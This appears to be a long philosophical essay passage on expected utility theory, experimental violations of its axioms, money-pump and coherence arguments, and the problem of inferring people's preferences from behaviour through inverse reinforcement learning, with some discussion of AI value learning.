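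Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them. This function gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery L is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The agent then considers L at least as good as another lottery M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

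The theorem implies only that we can describe agents' preferences as if they did this arithmetic, not that they actually do it. It also doesn't imply anything about what an agent should want, since even Gibbard's coherent Caligula can satisfy every axiom.

### A worked example

Ruth wants the hospital cleaner to get her £200 back. The cleaner could get all of it (A), £100 (B), or nothing (C). Ruth prefers A to B and B to C. Suppose Ruth is also indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C.

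We can choose any two numbers for the best and worst outcomes, as long as the best gets the higher one. If A gets 1 and C gets 0, then B's utility must equal the gamble's expected utility, which is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. If we choose 7 and 2 instead, B must get 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.

Now offer Ruth a better gamble, with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C:

| | Scale from 0 to 1 | Scale from 2 to 7 |
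|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 |
| B | 0.6 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| 70% chance of A, otherwise C | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 | 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 2 = 5.5 |

The gamble scores higher than B on both scales. To get from one scale to the other, we multiply by 5 and add 2. Multiplying by any positive number and adding any constant would give a scale that represents Ruth's preferences equally well. Similarly, converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the number but not how warm the day is.

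So neither the zero nor the unit means anything. Ruth's utility for C is 0 on one scale and 2 on the other, and we can't tell from either number whether she thinks C is bad. We also can't say that she finds A some number of times as good as B, because that ratio is 1 ÷ 0.6 on the first scale and 7 ÷ 5 on the second. But the step from C to B is one and a half times as large as the step from B to A on both scales, so comparisons between differences are meaningful in the theory.

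The numbers also don't measure how much Ruth cares compared with anybody else. Martin's workmate might rank these outcomes and gambles exactly as she does, and so get the same utilities, but hardly care what happens to the cleaner. If everyone's preferences count, as they do on some versions of the preference view, we need some other way to compare how much people care.

### Mental state or summary of choices?

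Modern economists treat the utility function as a convenient mathematical representation of a person's preferences, as Harsanyi explains in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. On this view, Ruth's 0.6 helps represent her preferences rather than measuring something in her mind. She gives A a higher utility than C simply because she prefers A, whether or not it would please her. Nineteenth-century economists such as William Stanley Jevons, by contrast, thought that utility measured happiness, the balance of pleasure over pain.

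Some economists, following Paul Samuelson's 1938 work, went further and defined preference by choice. On this account, called revealed preference theory, a person who prefers tea to coffee is one who tends to choose tea. The theory is attractive because we can observe what people choose, but not what they feel. It also makes completeness easy to satisfy, because a person who has to choose always chooses something.

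Most philosophers reject revealed preference theory, which treats an agent's preferences as patterns in her choices. Daniel Hausman, Franz Dietrich and Christian List regard preferences as mental attitudes that explain choices. If preferring tea is just tending to choose it, we can't explain why someone tends to choose tea by saying that she prefers it. We also couldn't recommend an operation to a patient on the grounds that it would best satisfy her preferences unless she had those preferences before she chose. Johanna Thoma and Kate Vredenburgh have recently defended the theory, at least for empirical economics, where the aim may be only to describe and predict what people do.

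Choices can also misrepresent what people want. If a man pours himself a glass of petrol because he thinks it's gin, his choice doesn't show that he prefers petrol. When an addict takes a drug he seriously wants to give up, Harsanyi counts the wish to give it up as the addict's real preference.

Defenders of the preference view need to side with the philosophers here. If the right act for Martin is the one he prefers, and what he prefers is whatever he chooses, then nothing he does with the wallet can be wrong, even by his own standards. Nobody who wants any ethics, however modest, should accept that conclusion.

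If preferences are mental attitudes, though, it is less clear what the utilities measure. *Expected utility* (Quiggin, 2002) describes an old dispute about this. Leonard Savage, who extended the theory to cases where agents must estimate the probabilities themselves, warned against confusing von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility with the older idea of utility in choices without risk. Kenneth Arrow called numerical utility without risk "a meaningless concept". Maurice Allais, the theory's best-known critic, disagreed with them.

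Suppose two people both insist that every extra pound is worth the same to them. One accepts a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing £100, and the other refuses it because she hates taking risks. The theory has to represent them as valuing money differently, although both deny it. Likewise, Ruth may give B a utility of 0.6 because she thinks the first £100 matters more to the cleaner than the second, or because she dislikes leaving the cleaner's rent to chance. Her choices between gambles would be the same either way.

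The economist Ken Binmore answers that the theory was never meant for people who like or dislike gambling itself, since the axiom about overall probabilities excludes them. His position is consistent, but it means that the utilities measure strength of preference only for people who are indifferent to gambling itself, and many people may not be.

### How people break the axioms

Whatever preferences are, experiments suggest that people's choices often don't fit the axioms. The most famous example comes from Allais, who published it in 1953. In one version, somebody draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and you choose between L1 and L2, and then between L3 and L4:

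| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose L2, because they would rather have $2,400 for certain than take even a small risk of getting nothing. They also choose L3, because they will probably get nothing anyway and might as well try for the larger prize. But no utility function fits both choices. Let the utility of $0 be 0, which we may do because the zero is arbitrary. Then:

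1. Preferring L2 to L1 means that u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500) + 0.66u($2,400).
2. Subtracting 0.66u($2,400) from both sides gives 0.34u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500).
3. Preferring L3 to L4 means that 0.33u($2,500) > 0.34u($2,400), which contradicts line 2.

These choices break Independence. L1 and L2 give the same prize as each other for tickets 35 to 100, and so do L3 and L4. If we ignore those tickets, L1 is the same as L3, and L2 is the same as L4.

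The effect is well known but not reliable. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called it "a fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one, and it tends to reverse in some other designs. So people don't simply overvalue certainty. But this sensitivity is also a problem for the view that people obey the axioms, because the axioms don't allow preferences to change with how an experimenter presents the gambles.

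Transitivity seems harder to break. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles in which the chance of winning rose as the prize fell:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

He showed the prizes as numbers but the chances only as black sectors on a disc, so that small differences in probability would be hard to see. He tested 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who tended to choose the gamble with the larger prize when the two were neighbours, but chose e over a. Those eight returned once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair of gambles 20 times in all.

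Six of the eight students had intransitive preferences, and for five of them the intransitivity was statistically significant at the 5% level. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Another explained that he took the higher prize when the difference between two gambles was small and the better chance when it was large. He didn't think this would lead to intransitive choices, but he wasn't sure.

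Tversky selected students who were likely to behave this way, so his experiment shows that intransitive preferences can occur, not that they are common. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, say that even the conclusion that they occur remained controversial because of his statistics. *Risky decision making* points out that a person might have a consistent ranking each time he chooses, but that the ranking might change between choices. Suppose he ranks three things in the order x, y, z a third of the time, y, z, x another third, and z, x, y the remaining third. He will then choose x over y two-thirds of the time, and will choose y over z and z over x equally often.

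This explanation narrowly fails for the student with the 85% figures. A consistent ranking can match at most four of his five usual choices, so if he switched among such rankings, he would make those choices at most 80% of the time on average. He made them 82% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But if the explanation is right, the student's preferences depend on when we ask him, which is nearly as bad for a theory that grounds ethics in preferences.

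### When the answer depends on the question

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) report a more troubling result in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of bets with similar expected winnings. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it.

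Anyone who prefers the safer bet should want more money for it. But when students had chosen the safer bet, they usually put a higher price on the riskier one, and 127 of them (73%) did so every time. The opposite reversal was rare, so carelessness can't be the main explanation. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down far enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and focus more on the chances of winning.

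No money was at stake in that experiment, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another in which 14 students played the bets for real. Each student made every choice and set every price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and urged him to reconsider. When the students chose the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the riskier one more than half the time. One student chose the safer of two bets all three times, but priced it at 400 points each time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked him in an interview whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said yes.

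In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic report that they later found the same reversals in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott describe their own experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Collins and James (2015), the reversals survived Grether and Plott's changes to the method. James Cox and Grether reduced them in 1996, but only by having people trade in markets with others instead of naming prices on their own.

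These results make it hard to say what the student in the interview prefers. He chooses the safer bet but puts a higher price on the riskier one, and he stands by both answers. If what is good relative to him is whatever he prefers, there seems to be no fact about which bet is better. A town could have the same problem choosing between a scheme that was almost sure to help a few people slightly and one that might help them a great deal. The residents might vote for the safe scheme but offer to pay more for the risky one.

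A defender can reply that the experimenters chose bets that were nearly equal in value. Ruth would give the same answer however we asked whether the cleaner should get £200 or nothing, and most people's opposition to murder is at least as stable. So the experiments show only that people's preferences are less exact than the theory requires, not that people have no real preferences. Inexact preferences may be enough to condemn theft, but not to settle close cases.

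In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a paper on making AI systems act in accordance with human values, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) draw the broader conclusion that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. If they are right, someone who grounds ethics in preferences has left out the reasons and values behind them. But those values could still be attitudes, as they are for Lewis, and moral facts would then depend on those attitudes, though not on a ranking of options.

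### Money pumps

Perhaps these people are simply being irrational, and ethics should rest on the preferences they would have if they were rational. The usual argument that rational agents obey Transitivity is that other people could take their money if they didn't. Suppose that Tversky's student prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a, and would pay a cent to exchange any gamble for one he prefers. He starts with e:

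1. He pays a cent to exchange e for d.
2. He pays a cent to exchange d for c.
3. He pays a cent to exchange c for b.
4. He pays a cent to exchange b for a.
5. He pays a cent to exchange a for e.

He now has the gamble he started with and is five cents poorer. Decision theorists call this a money pump, because someone could repeat it until he had nothing left.

In practice the student would probably notice and stop. But he preferred to make every exchange, and together the exchanges left him worse off by his own standards. This seems a good reason for him to change one of his preferences, but it doesn't determine which one. He could break the circle by reversing any of the five, and each reversal would put a different gamble at the top of his ranking. Unless he has some further preference that determines which to reverse, "what he would prefer if he were consistent" has no single answer.

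Some writers on AI safety have relied on a much more ambitious argument of this kind:

1. There are "coherence theorems" which prove that any agent we can't describe as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
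3. So we will be able to describe sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that the first premise is false because nobody has proved such a theorem. Dominated strategies do not appear in Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Dutch book arguments show that agents with inconsistent degrees of belief can accept bets that are certain to lose money, but these arguments do not constrain agents' preferences. The complete class theorem, which people also cite, assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

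The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money-pump arguments for all four axioms. But Thornley points out that these are arguments with disputable assumptions, not theorems, and that Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity, Continuity and Independence all assume Completeness. His defence of all four axioms therefore depends on whether a rational agent must be able to compare any two options.

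### Gaps in a ranking

Suppose someone offers you either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer one to the other. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two pots of ten dollars would make you prefer that pot. If the extra dollar makes no difference, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

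Having to choose between two options doesn't give you a preference, because you might pick one arbitrarily. The mathematician Robert Aumann thought in 1962 that Completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom, since rationality does not seem to require definite preferences between highly hypothetical options. People can easily lack preferences when they compare moral outcomes. Ruth, for example, may have no view about whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to live to sixty.

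There is a money pump for incomplete preferences too, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested:

1. You have the egg and a dollar.
2. Someone offers you the album in exchange for both. You don't prefer what you have, so you may accept.
3. The same person then offers you the egg, without the dollar, in exchange for the album. You don't prefer the album, so you may accept again.
4. You now have the egg alone, although you could have kept the egg and the dollar.

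But unlike Tversky's student, you did not prefer to make either exchange. Thornley proposes a policy that would protect you, under which you never choose anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar for the album, you would refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. The policy never requires you to act against a preference, as long as your strict preferences are transitive and you know in advance what exchanges you will face.

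The policy does make your choices depend on the past. Someone who had always owned the album could exchange it for the egg, while you could not, although you both have the same album and the same preferences. This looks odd, but people often consider what they have already given up, and doing so isn't obviously irrational.

One critic answered Thornley with a small theorem. If an agent puts a price on every possible exchange and nobody can pump money from it, its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility. The critic agreed that the theorem assumes Completeness, because the agent has a price for everything. By the end they disagreed mostly about what counts as a "coherence theorem". Thornley seems to be right on the more important point, that an agent can avoid money pumps without having complete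 preferences.

Decision theorists can still represent incomplete preferences with numbers by using several utility functions instead of one. Literacy scores higher on some of Ruth's functions, and long life scores higher on others. On one popular rule, an option is acceptable unless some alternative scores at least as well on every function and better on at least one. This rule allows Ruth to support either project, but it forbids her to teach one person to read if she could teach two for the same effort.

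If ethics rests on Ruth's preferences, neither project is better relative to her, and they are not equally good either. Many people will find this more believable than the claim that reading and years of life must have an exact exchange rate. But it means the preference view will sometimes leave options unranked, even for one agent who has made no mistake.

### Describing outcomes more finely

People who make Allais's choices can also defend them by saying that getting nothing from L1 is worse than getting nothing from L3, because you will be disappointed that you gave up a certain $2,400. John Broome suggests that if it is rational to care about this, we should include it in the description of the outcome. L1 then offers a chance of "$0 and disappointment", while L3 offers a chance of plain "$0", so L1 and L3 are no longer the same when we ignore tickets 35 to 100, and the choices don't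 break Independence.

This is reasonable for disappointment, since an accurate description of an outcome should include what people care about. But we can do the same for almost any choice. Tversky's student could say that having e when he might have had a is a different outcome from having e when he might have had d. His preferences would then never be circular. Even the money pump would no longer show that he loses by his own standards, because after five exchanges he would have something different from what he started with. If every set of choices can be made to satisfy the axioms this way, the axioms rule nothing out, and "be consistent" is empty advice.

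One way to avoid this, which Broome and others defend, is to count two outcomes as different only if it is reasonable to care about the difference. It may be reasonable to care about disappointment but not about whether someone offered you a or d. This gives the axioms some force again, but it relies on a standard of what is worth caring about. For people who ground ethics in preferences, the agent's preferences were supposed to supply that standard, so this raises the same problem as adding altruism to the ideal conditions for reflection.

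Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, instead treats expected utility theory as a way of organising a description of what agents believe and want, and accepts that it is not a test they can fail. That may suit an economist, but it means giving up the idea that people should correct their preferences to satisfy the axioms.

A defender of the preference view can try to let the agent decide which differences matter. When Savage first saw Allais's problem, he made choices that his own theory forbids, but on reflection he decided they were a mistake and changed them. Someone else might think just as hard and decide that the disappointment is worth avoiding. On this approach, Savage's original choices were inconsistent and the other person's identical choices were not. This avoids an outside standard of what is reasonable only if preferences are mental attitudes and people can tell on reflection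 what they care about. The student in Lichtenstein's interview casts doubt on the second condition, because he had every chance to reflect and was still satisfied with both answers.

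## Can an agent's preferences be worked out from its behaviour?

If preferences are mental attitudes, the obvious evidence for them is what people do, but this evidence can mislead if people act against their preferences. In the 2011 LessWrong discussion, NMJablonski described a world of intelligent agents trying to fulfil their preferences, and a commenter called Marius replied that plenty of people try to do things contrary to theirs.

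Another participant gave the example "I prefer not to stay up late, but here I am doing it." They didn't count this as acting against a preference, because their preference at that moment was to keep typing. Marius answered that if "preference" covers whatever a person is striving for right now, it just means behaviour. "Morality is a matter of preferences" then means only that morality is behaviour, which isn't a very interesting claim. But if people can act against their preferences, something other than their actions must determine what they prefer.

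Marius suggested separating preferences from habits. A man who wants to save room for a delicious pizza may still eat the soggy chips in front of him. On this proposal, he prefers the pizza and eats the chips out of habit. That fits ordinary speech, but an observer who sees him eat the chips can't tell from that alone whether he is acting on a preference or a habit.

The difference mattered to TimFreeman because he had drafted a specification for an AI that would infer what everybody prefers and try to provide it. If the AI counted his weakness of will as a preference, it would help him put off his work. He wanted to treat weakness of will as a failure to act purposefully. But he admitted that if nothing could cure it, it would be hard to say in what sense he wanted to do the work at all, and perhaps he only liked the sound of it. He thought the important preference might be that he would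 want a cure if there were one.

### Working backwards

In machine learning, a reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, much as a utility function assigns one to each outcome. Reinforcement learning trains a program to earn a high total from a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out the reward function from the behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions for which a given pattern of behaviour is the best possible.

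An agent's behaviour always fits more than one set of preferences. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. If nothing matters to a person typing at midnight, staying up and going to bed are equally good for her, so either choice fits. Early methods avoided this answer by looking for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. But the researcher chooses that criterion, and nothing the typist does shows that her preferences are as strong as they could be.

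All this assumes that people choose perfectly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into behaviour, mistakes included. Her policy π lists what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. An observer who knows π must work out both p and R.

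Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that produces π whatever R is. So any behaviour is compatible with any preferences, if we are free to choose the planner. Martin's keeping the wallet fits all of these accounts:

| What Martin wants | How he turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
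| The £200 | Sensibly |
| The owner to have her money back | Sensibly, except that he gives in to temptation |
| Nothing at all | He follows a fixed list of actions, whatever he wants |
| To do exactly what is on that list | He always does what he most wants |
| To avoid doing what is on that list | He always does what he least wants |

Watching Martin for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict everything he would ever do. Not knowing what he wants can also lead a helper to serve him badly. Regret is the gap between the best result a person could have had, judged by what he wants, and the result he gets. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever a helper does, there is some possible set of wants for which the regret is at least half the largest regret that any helper could cause.

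### Do simple explanations win?

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argued as follows:

1. Any account that fits Martin's behaviour can be used to generate that behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
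2. Each of the last three accounts in the table needs only a program that generates the behaviour, plus a few extra lines.
3. So these three are among the simplest accounts that fit.
4. We can also take any account that fits, reverse everything Martin wants, and have the planner pursue the opposite of what he wants. The result fits equally well and is about as simple.

These results hold only for a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could design a language in which the whole program for the account we find sensible is "0". They also hold for measures of simplicity that penalise slow programs, at least if planners can read the code for a reward function.

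Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the sensible account is much more complex than the silly ones. It has to specify every bias a person has and its strength. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include such details.

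This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. An account can be complicated and still be the simplest one that fits, because people's behaviour is complicated. If human brains contain wants and a way of pursuing them, describing both may be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. By the same reasoning, we could replace the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe with a single law that everything happens as it does, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to physics.

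Simplicity seems to help us judge people's motives. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, always in public, and to ineffective charities. We could suppose that he cares and add a separate excuse for each fact. It's simpler to suppose that he wants people to think he cares, and many of us would draw that conclusion.

But simplicity can't rule out the reversed account. A program that picks the action with the lowest score is no longer than one that picks the highest, and changing every plus to a minus in a list of scores barely changes its length. In physics, we rarely need to choose between two theories that agree about everything that would happen in any circumstances. We do need to choose here, because the two accounts give opposite answers about what would be good for Martin, even though they agree about everything he would do.

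### Cake or salad

Researchers usually assume that people are more likely to choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones. In the most common formula, the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(βu), where u is the option's value to her and β measures how consistently she chooses better options.

Suppose that a woman can have cake or salad with her lunch, and picks cake 80% of the time. Then:

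0.8 / 0.2 = exp(β × (u(cake) − u(salad)))

Taking logarithms gives β × (u(cake) − u(salad)) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Her choices tell us this product and nothing more:

| Consistency (β) | u(cake) − u(salad) | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | Cake |
| 2 | 0.69 | Cake, half as strongly on this scale |
| −1 | −1.39 | Salad, but she tends to choose what she likes less |

The difference between the first two rows may not matter, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. It does matter if her consistency varies. Suppose she also takes the bus instead of driving 80% of the time, and is twice as consistent about transport as about food. Although the percentages are the same, the difference in utility between bus and car is only half as large as the difference between cake and salad.

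The third row looks absurd, but a more ordinary mistake can have the same effect. Suppose β is 1 and the canteen puts the cake at eye level, which affects her choice as much as 2 extra units of value would, without making the cake any better for her. Then u(cake) − u(salad) + 2 = 1.39, so the difference in value is −0.61, which means she prefers salad even though she eats cake four days out of five.

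Even the days when she chose salad can be interpreted in two ways. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares economists' methods with those of machine-learning researchers and finds that both use essentially this formula. Economists suppose that she always picks what is best for her, and that her choices look random only because we can't see her tastes change. On that reading, she preferred salad on one day in five and made no mistakes. If the randomness is error instead, she was wrong to choose salad. Someone who thinks the right choice for her is the one she prefers will therefore judge those days differently depending on the interpretation, and the formula fits her choices equally well under both.

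### Which choices are mistakes?

Psychologists know a good deal about the errors people make, so perhaps we can assume that the woman typing at midnight makes typical ones. Researchers have built models of people who plan only a few steps ahead, or who give too much weight to whatever is about to happen. Using such a model, we might infer that she wants to sleep but overvalues the next half-hour.

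The conclusion depends on treating her midnight wish as the error. We could equally say that in the afternoon she undervalues the pleasure of talking to people online at night. To call something a bias, we need a view of what people would do without it, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people disagree about this. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's gambles. Their respondents disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

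We could instead ask the woman what she prefers. If she says "salad", we have good evidence against the first two rows of the table. But speaking is also behaviour, so we need an account of how her wants lead to her words. She may, for example, be trying to impress a doctor. TimFreeman had the same doubt about himself when he wondered whether he only liked the sound of doing worthwhile things. To trust what she says over what she eats, we have to judge that she is more likely to make a mistake when choosing lunch than when describing her preferences. This is often true of people on diets, but often not of people who say they enjoy difficult novels.

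Companies that train AI systems often ask people which of two answers they prefer, and fit a reward function to the replies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that such comparisons identify only differences in reward, and only for the kinds of answers that people compared. It concludes that the method can produce useful systems, but that the learned reward doesn't measure people's welfare without further assumptions about what it represents.

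Looking inside the agent is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, perhaps because she wants his money and has worked out that two tens are unlikely. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have decided from his manner that he must have the tens. She makes the same move whether she wants to win or to lose.

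If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. We could then tell what she wanted, provided that the parts of the program do what their labels suggest. Brains don't have labels, so a scientist would have to work out which activity represents the cards, which represents Bob and which represents wanting something. The typist's brain presumably contains both a wish to sleep and a wish to type. A complete scan might show how strong each was at midnight, but not that the stronger one was a mistake.

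Armstrong later proposed a way to build a utility function from what is in people's heads. In *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, he says that people's actions and words can both misrepresent their preferences. He locates preferences in people's mental models, where they imagine possibilities and judge some better than others. For example, someone going to the cinema may imagine the evening with and without a friend, and judge it better with the friend. Armstrong calls this a partial preference because it covers only a small part of life and the person ignores the rest of the world while forming it.

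His agenda has two parts. Researchers would first identify a person's partial preferences and then combine them by stated rules:

- Preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow, are added together. Few of them are exact opposites, so this removes most conflicts.
- Preferences about oneself, such as wanting to believe only what is true, are more fragile. A smoother rule combines them so that the person doesn't lose too much of any one.
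- Preferences that rest on false beliefs are removed or changed.
- The person's preferences about her own preferences can override these defaults, within limits that ensure the process reaches an answer.

The woman at lunch might have one partial preference for the taste of cake and another for being someone who eats well. Armstrong's rules would combine both into a utility function, along with any wish she had to care less about cake. He later worked through the procedure for a simple imaginary agent with contradictory preferences in *Full toy model for preference learning*, and came to think there might be a cleaner way to combine such preferences.

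Armstrong's method involves many choices, and he writes down as many of them as he can so that other people can see them. He wants an adequate result, not an ideal one. He distrusts methods that keep revising a person's values until the person approves of them, because the final values could be very far from the original ones. These precautions are sensible, but treating imagined judgments as preferences, and habits as something else, already settles much of the dispute between Marius and the typist. If the woman reaches for cake without imagining anything, Armstrong's method doesn't count that as a preference, while an economist might.

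### How far does partial knowledge help?

We can learn something about people's preferences from what they do without knowing exactly how they turn those preferences into actions. Google has used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. According to Rawat and Rust, recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16–24%. Drivers know roughly where they are going and rarely want to arrive late, so it is reasonable to treat most of their choices as sensible.

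Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how wrong an observer can be about the planner and still identify what a person wants. They gave a fuller answer in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). If the observer assumes that people always choose the best action, any error in that assumption can lead to a wrong conclusion about what they want. An observer who uses the noisy-choice formula can be wrong about the planner and still identify the best actions, as long as the person is most likely, in every situation, to do what is in fact best for her. To rank all her possible ways of behaving correctly, the observer must be right about everything in the formula except β.

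Weakness of will breaks this condition, because it can lead people to do something other than what is best most of the time. If the typist stays up five nights a week and wishes she didn't, the formula gives the wrong answer.

Skalse and Abate also found that even a small error about how much a person discounts the future can lead to very large errors about what she wants. In a simplified version of the typist's case, another hour online is worth 1 to her tonight, and T is how bad tomorrow's tiredness will be. If she gives tomorrow full weight and still stays up, T must be less than 1. If she gives it half weight, T could be anything up to 2, so the tiredness might be nearly twice as bad as the hour is good. The same kind of error arises if the observer is wrong about what her actions lead to. A woman who eats cake because she thinks it is sugar-free may look as if she doesn't care about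 sugar.

Suppose, then, that we know the planner exactly, and also how much the person cares about the future and what her actions lead to. A theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even this doesn't give a unique answer, for agents who follow the noisy-choice formula. If r is one reward function that fits, then so is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[h(s′)] − h(s)

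for any function h. Here s is the present situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation, γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step compared with this one, and E stands for the average over what might happen next. In words, we can add a bonus for reaching a situation if we take it away again at the next step.

For example, a man who goes to the gym every morning may enjoy the gym, or he may dislike it and enjoy how he feels afterwards. He behaves the same way in both cases, because moving some of the value from one moment to the other leaves the total unchanged. Researchers can get a single answer by fixing some of the values in advance, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does. Economists often assume they know the value of one option, such as doing nothing, in every situation. Rawat and Rust call this assumption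 "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can fit everything the man has done and still mispredict what he would do if a drug gave him the same feeling without the exercise.

Observing people in different circumstances makes their preferences easier to work out. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments are enough to identify rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. We would learn a lot about why the man used to exercise by seeing how he behaved after the drug became available. But the proof assumes that he follows the noisy-choice formula, so we can use it to narrow down his wants only once we have decided how he makes mistakes.

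When researchers leave part of the planner unknown, they get a range of answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers people who sensibly weigh the effort of attention against its benefits. Observing such a person in several environments yields a set of possible answers for her utilities and for how much effort attention takes. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) assumes approximately rational players, whose exact rewards are impossible to recover if they have too few actions to choose from. The paper therefore looks for a reward function that leads to roughly the same behaviour as the true one. This is enough to predict what a player will do, but not enough for ethics, because the same behaviour can fit different accounts of what a person wants.

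### Is there anything to know?

One response is that there was never a fact about what people prefer. *Morality is not about willpower*, a LessWrong post, describes values and utility functions as models we construct to explain our behaviour. With enough parameters, such a model can fit any behaviour, however the brain produces it. If preferences are only models of this kind, Martin doesn't really want either the money or its opposite. These are two descriptions of his behaviour, and we use the more convenient one.

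Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that the same behaviour is compatible with different preferences, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about which preferences an agent has. Alice's poker game shows that the difference can still be real. She either wants Bob's money or wants to lose to him, and somebody who understood her mind well enough would know which. The theorem is a much bigger problem for anyone who defines preferences as patterns of choice. The observer in the theorem already knows every choice the person would ever make, so on that definition no further fact could make one account of the person's preferences true and the reversed account false.

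If preferences are mental attitudes, we can reject the reversed account because of what "want" means. A want is, among other things, a state that tends to make a person bring about what she wants, given what she believes. Somebody who flinches from flames, takes painkillers and begs for the burning to stop doesn't secretly love pain and always act against it. This rules out an agent who always acts against her wants, but not one who sometimes fails to do what she wants, so we still can't tell which of the typist's nights were failures.

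Armstrong and Mindermann think people agree about each other's motives as often as they do because they share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative and treat their result as an instance of Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. That goes a little too far, because whether Alice wants Bob's money is a question of fact. Hume's point fits the typist much better. If we knew how much she wanted to sleep in the afternoon, how much she wanted to type at midnight and how much she regretted it at breakfast, we would have no more facts about her wants to discover. We could still ask which of those wants an AI like TimFreeman's should help her satisfy.

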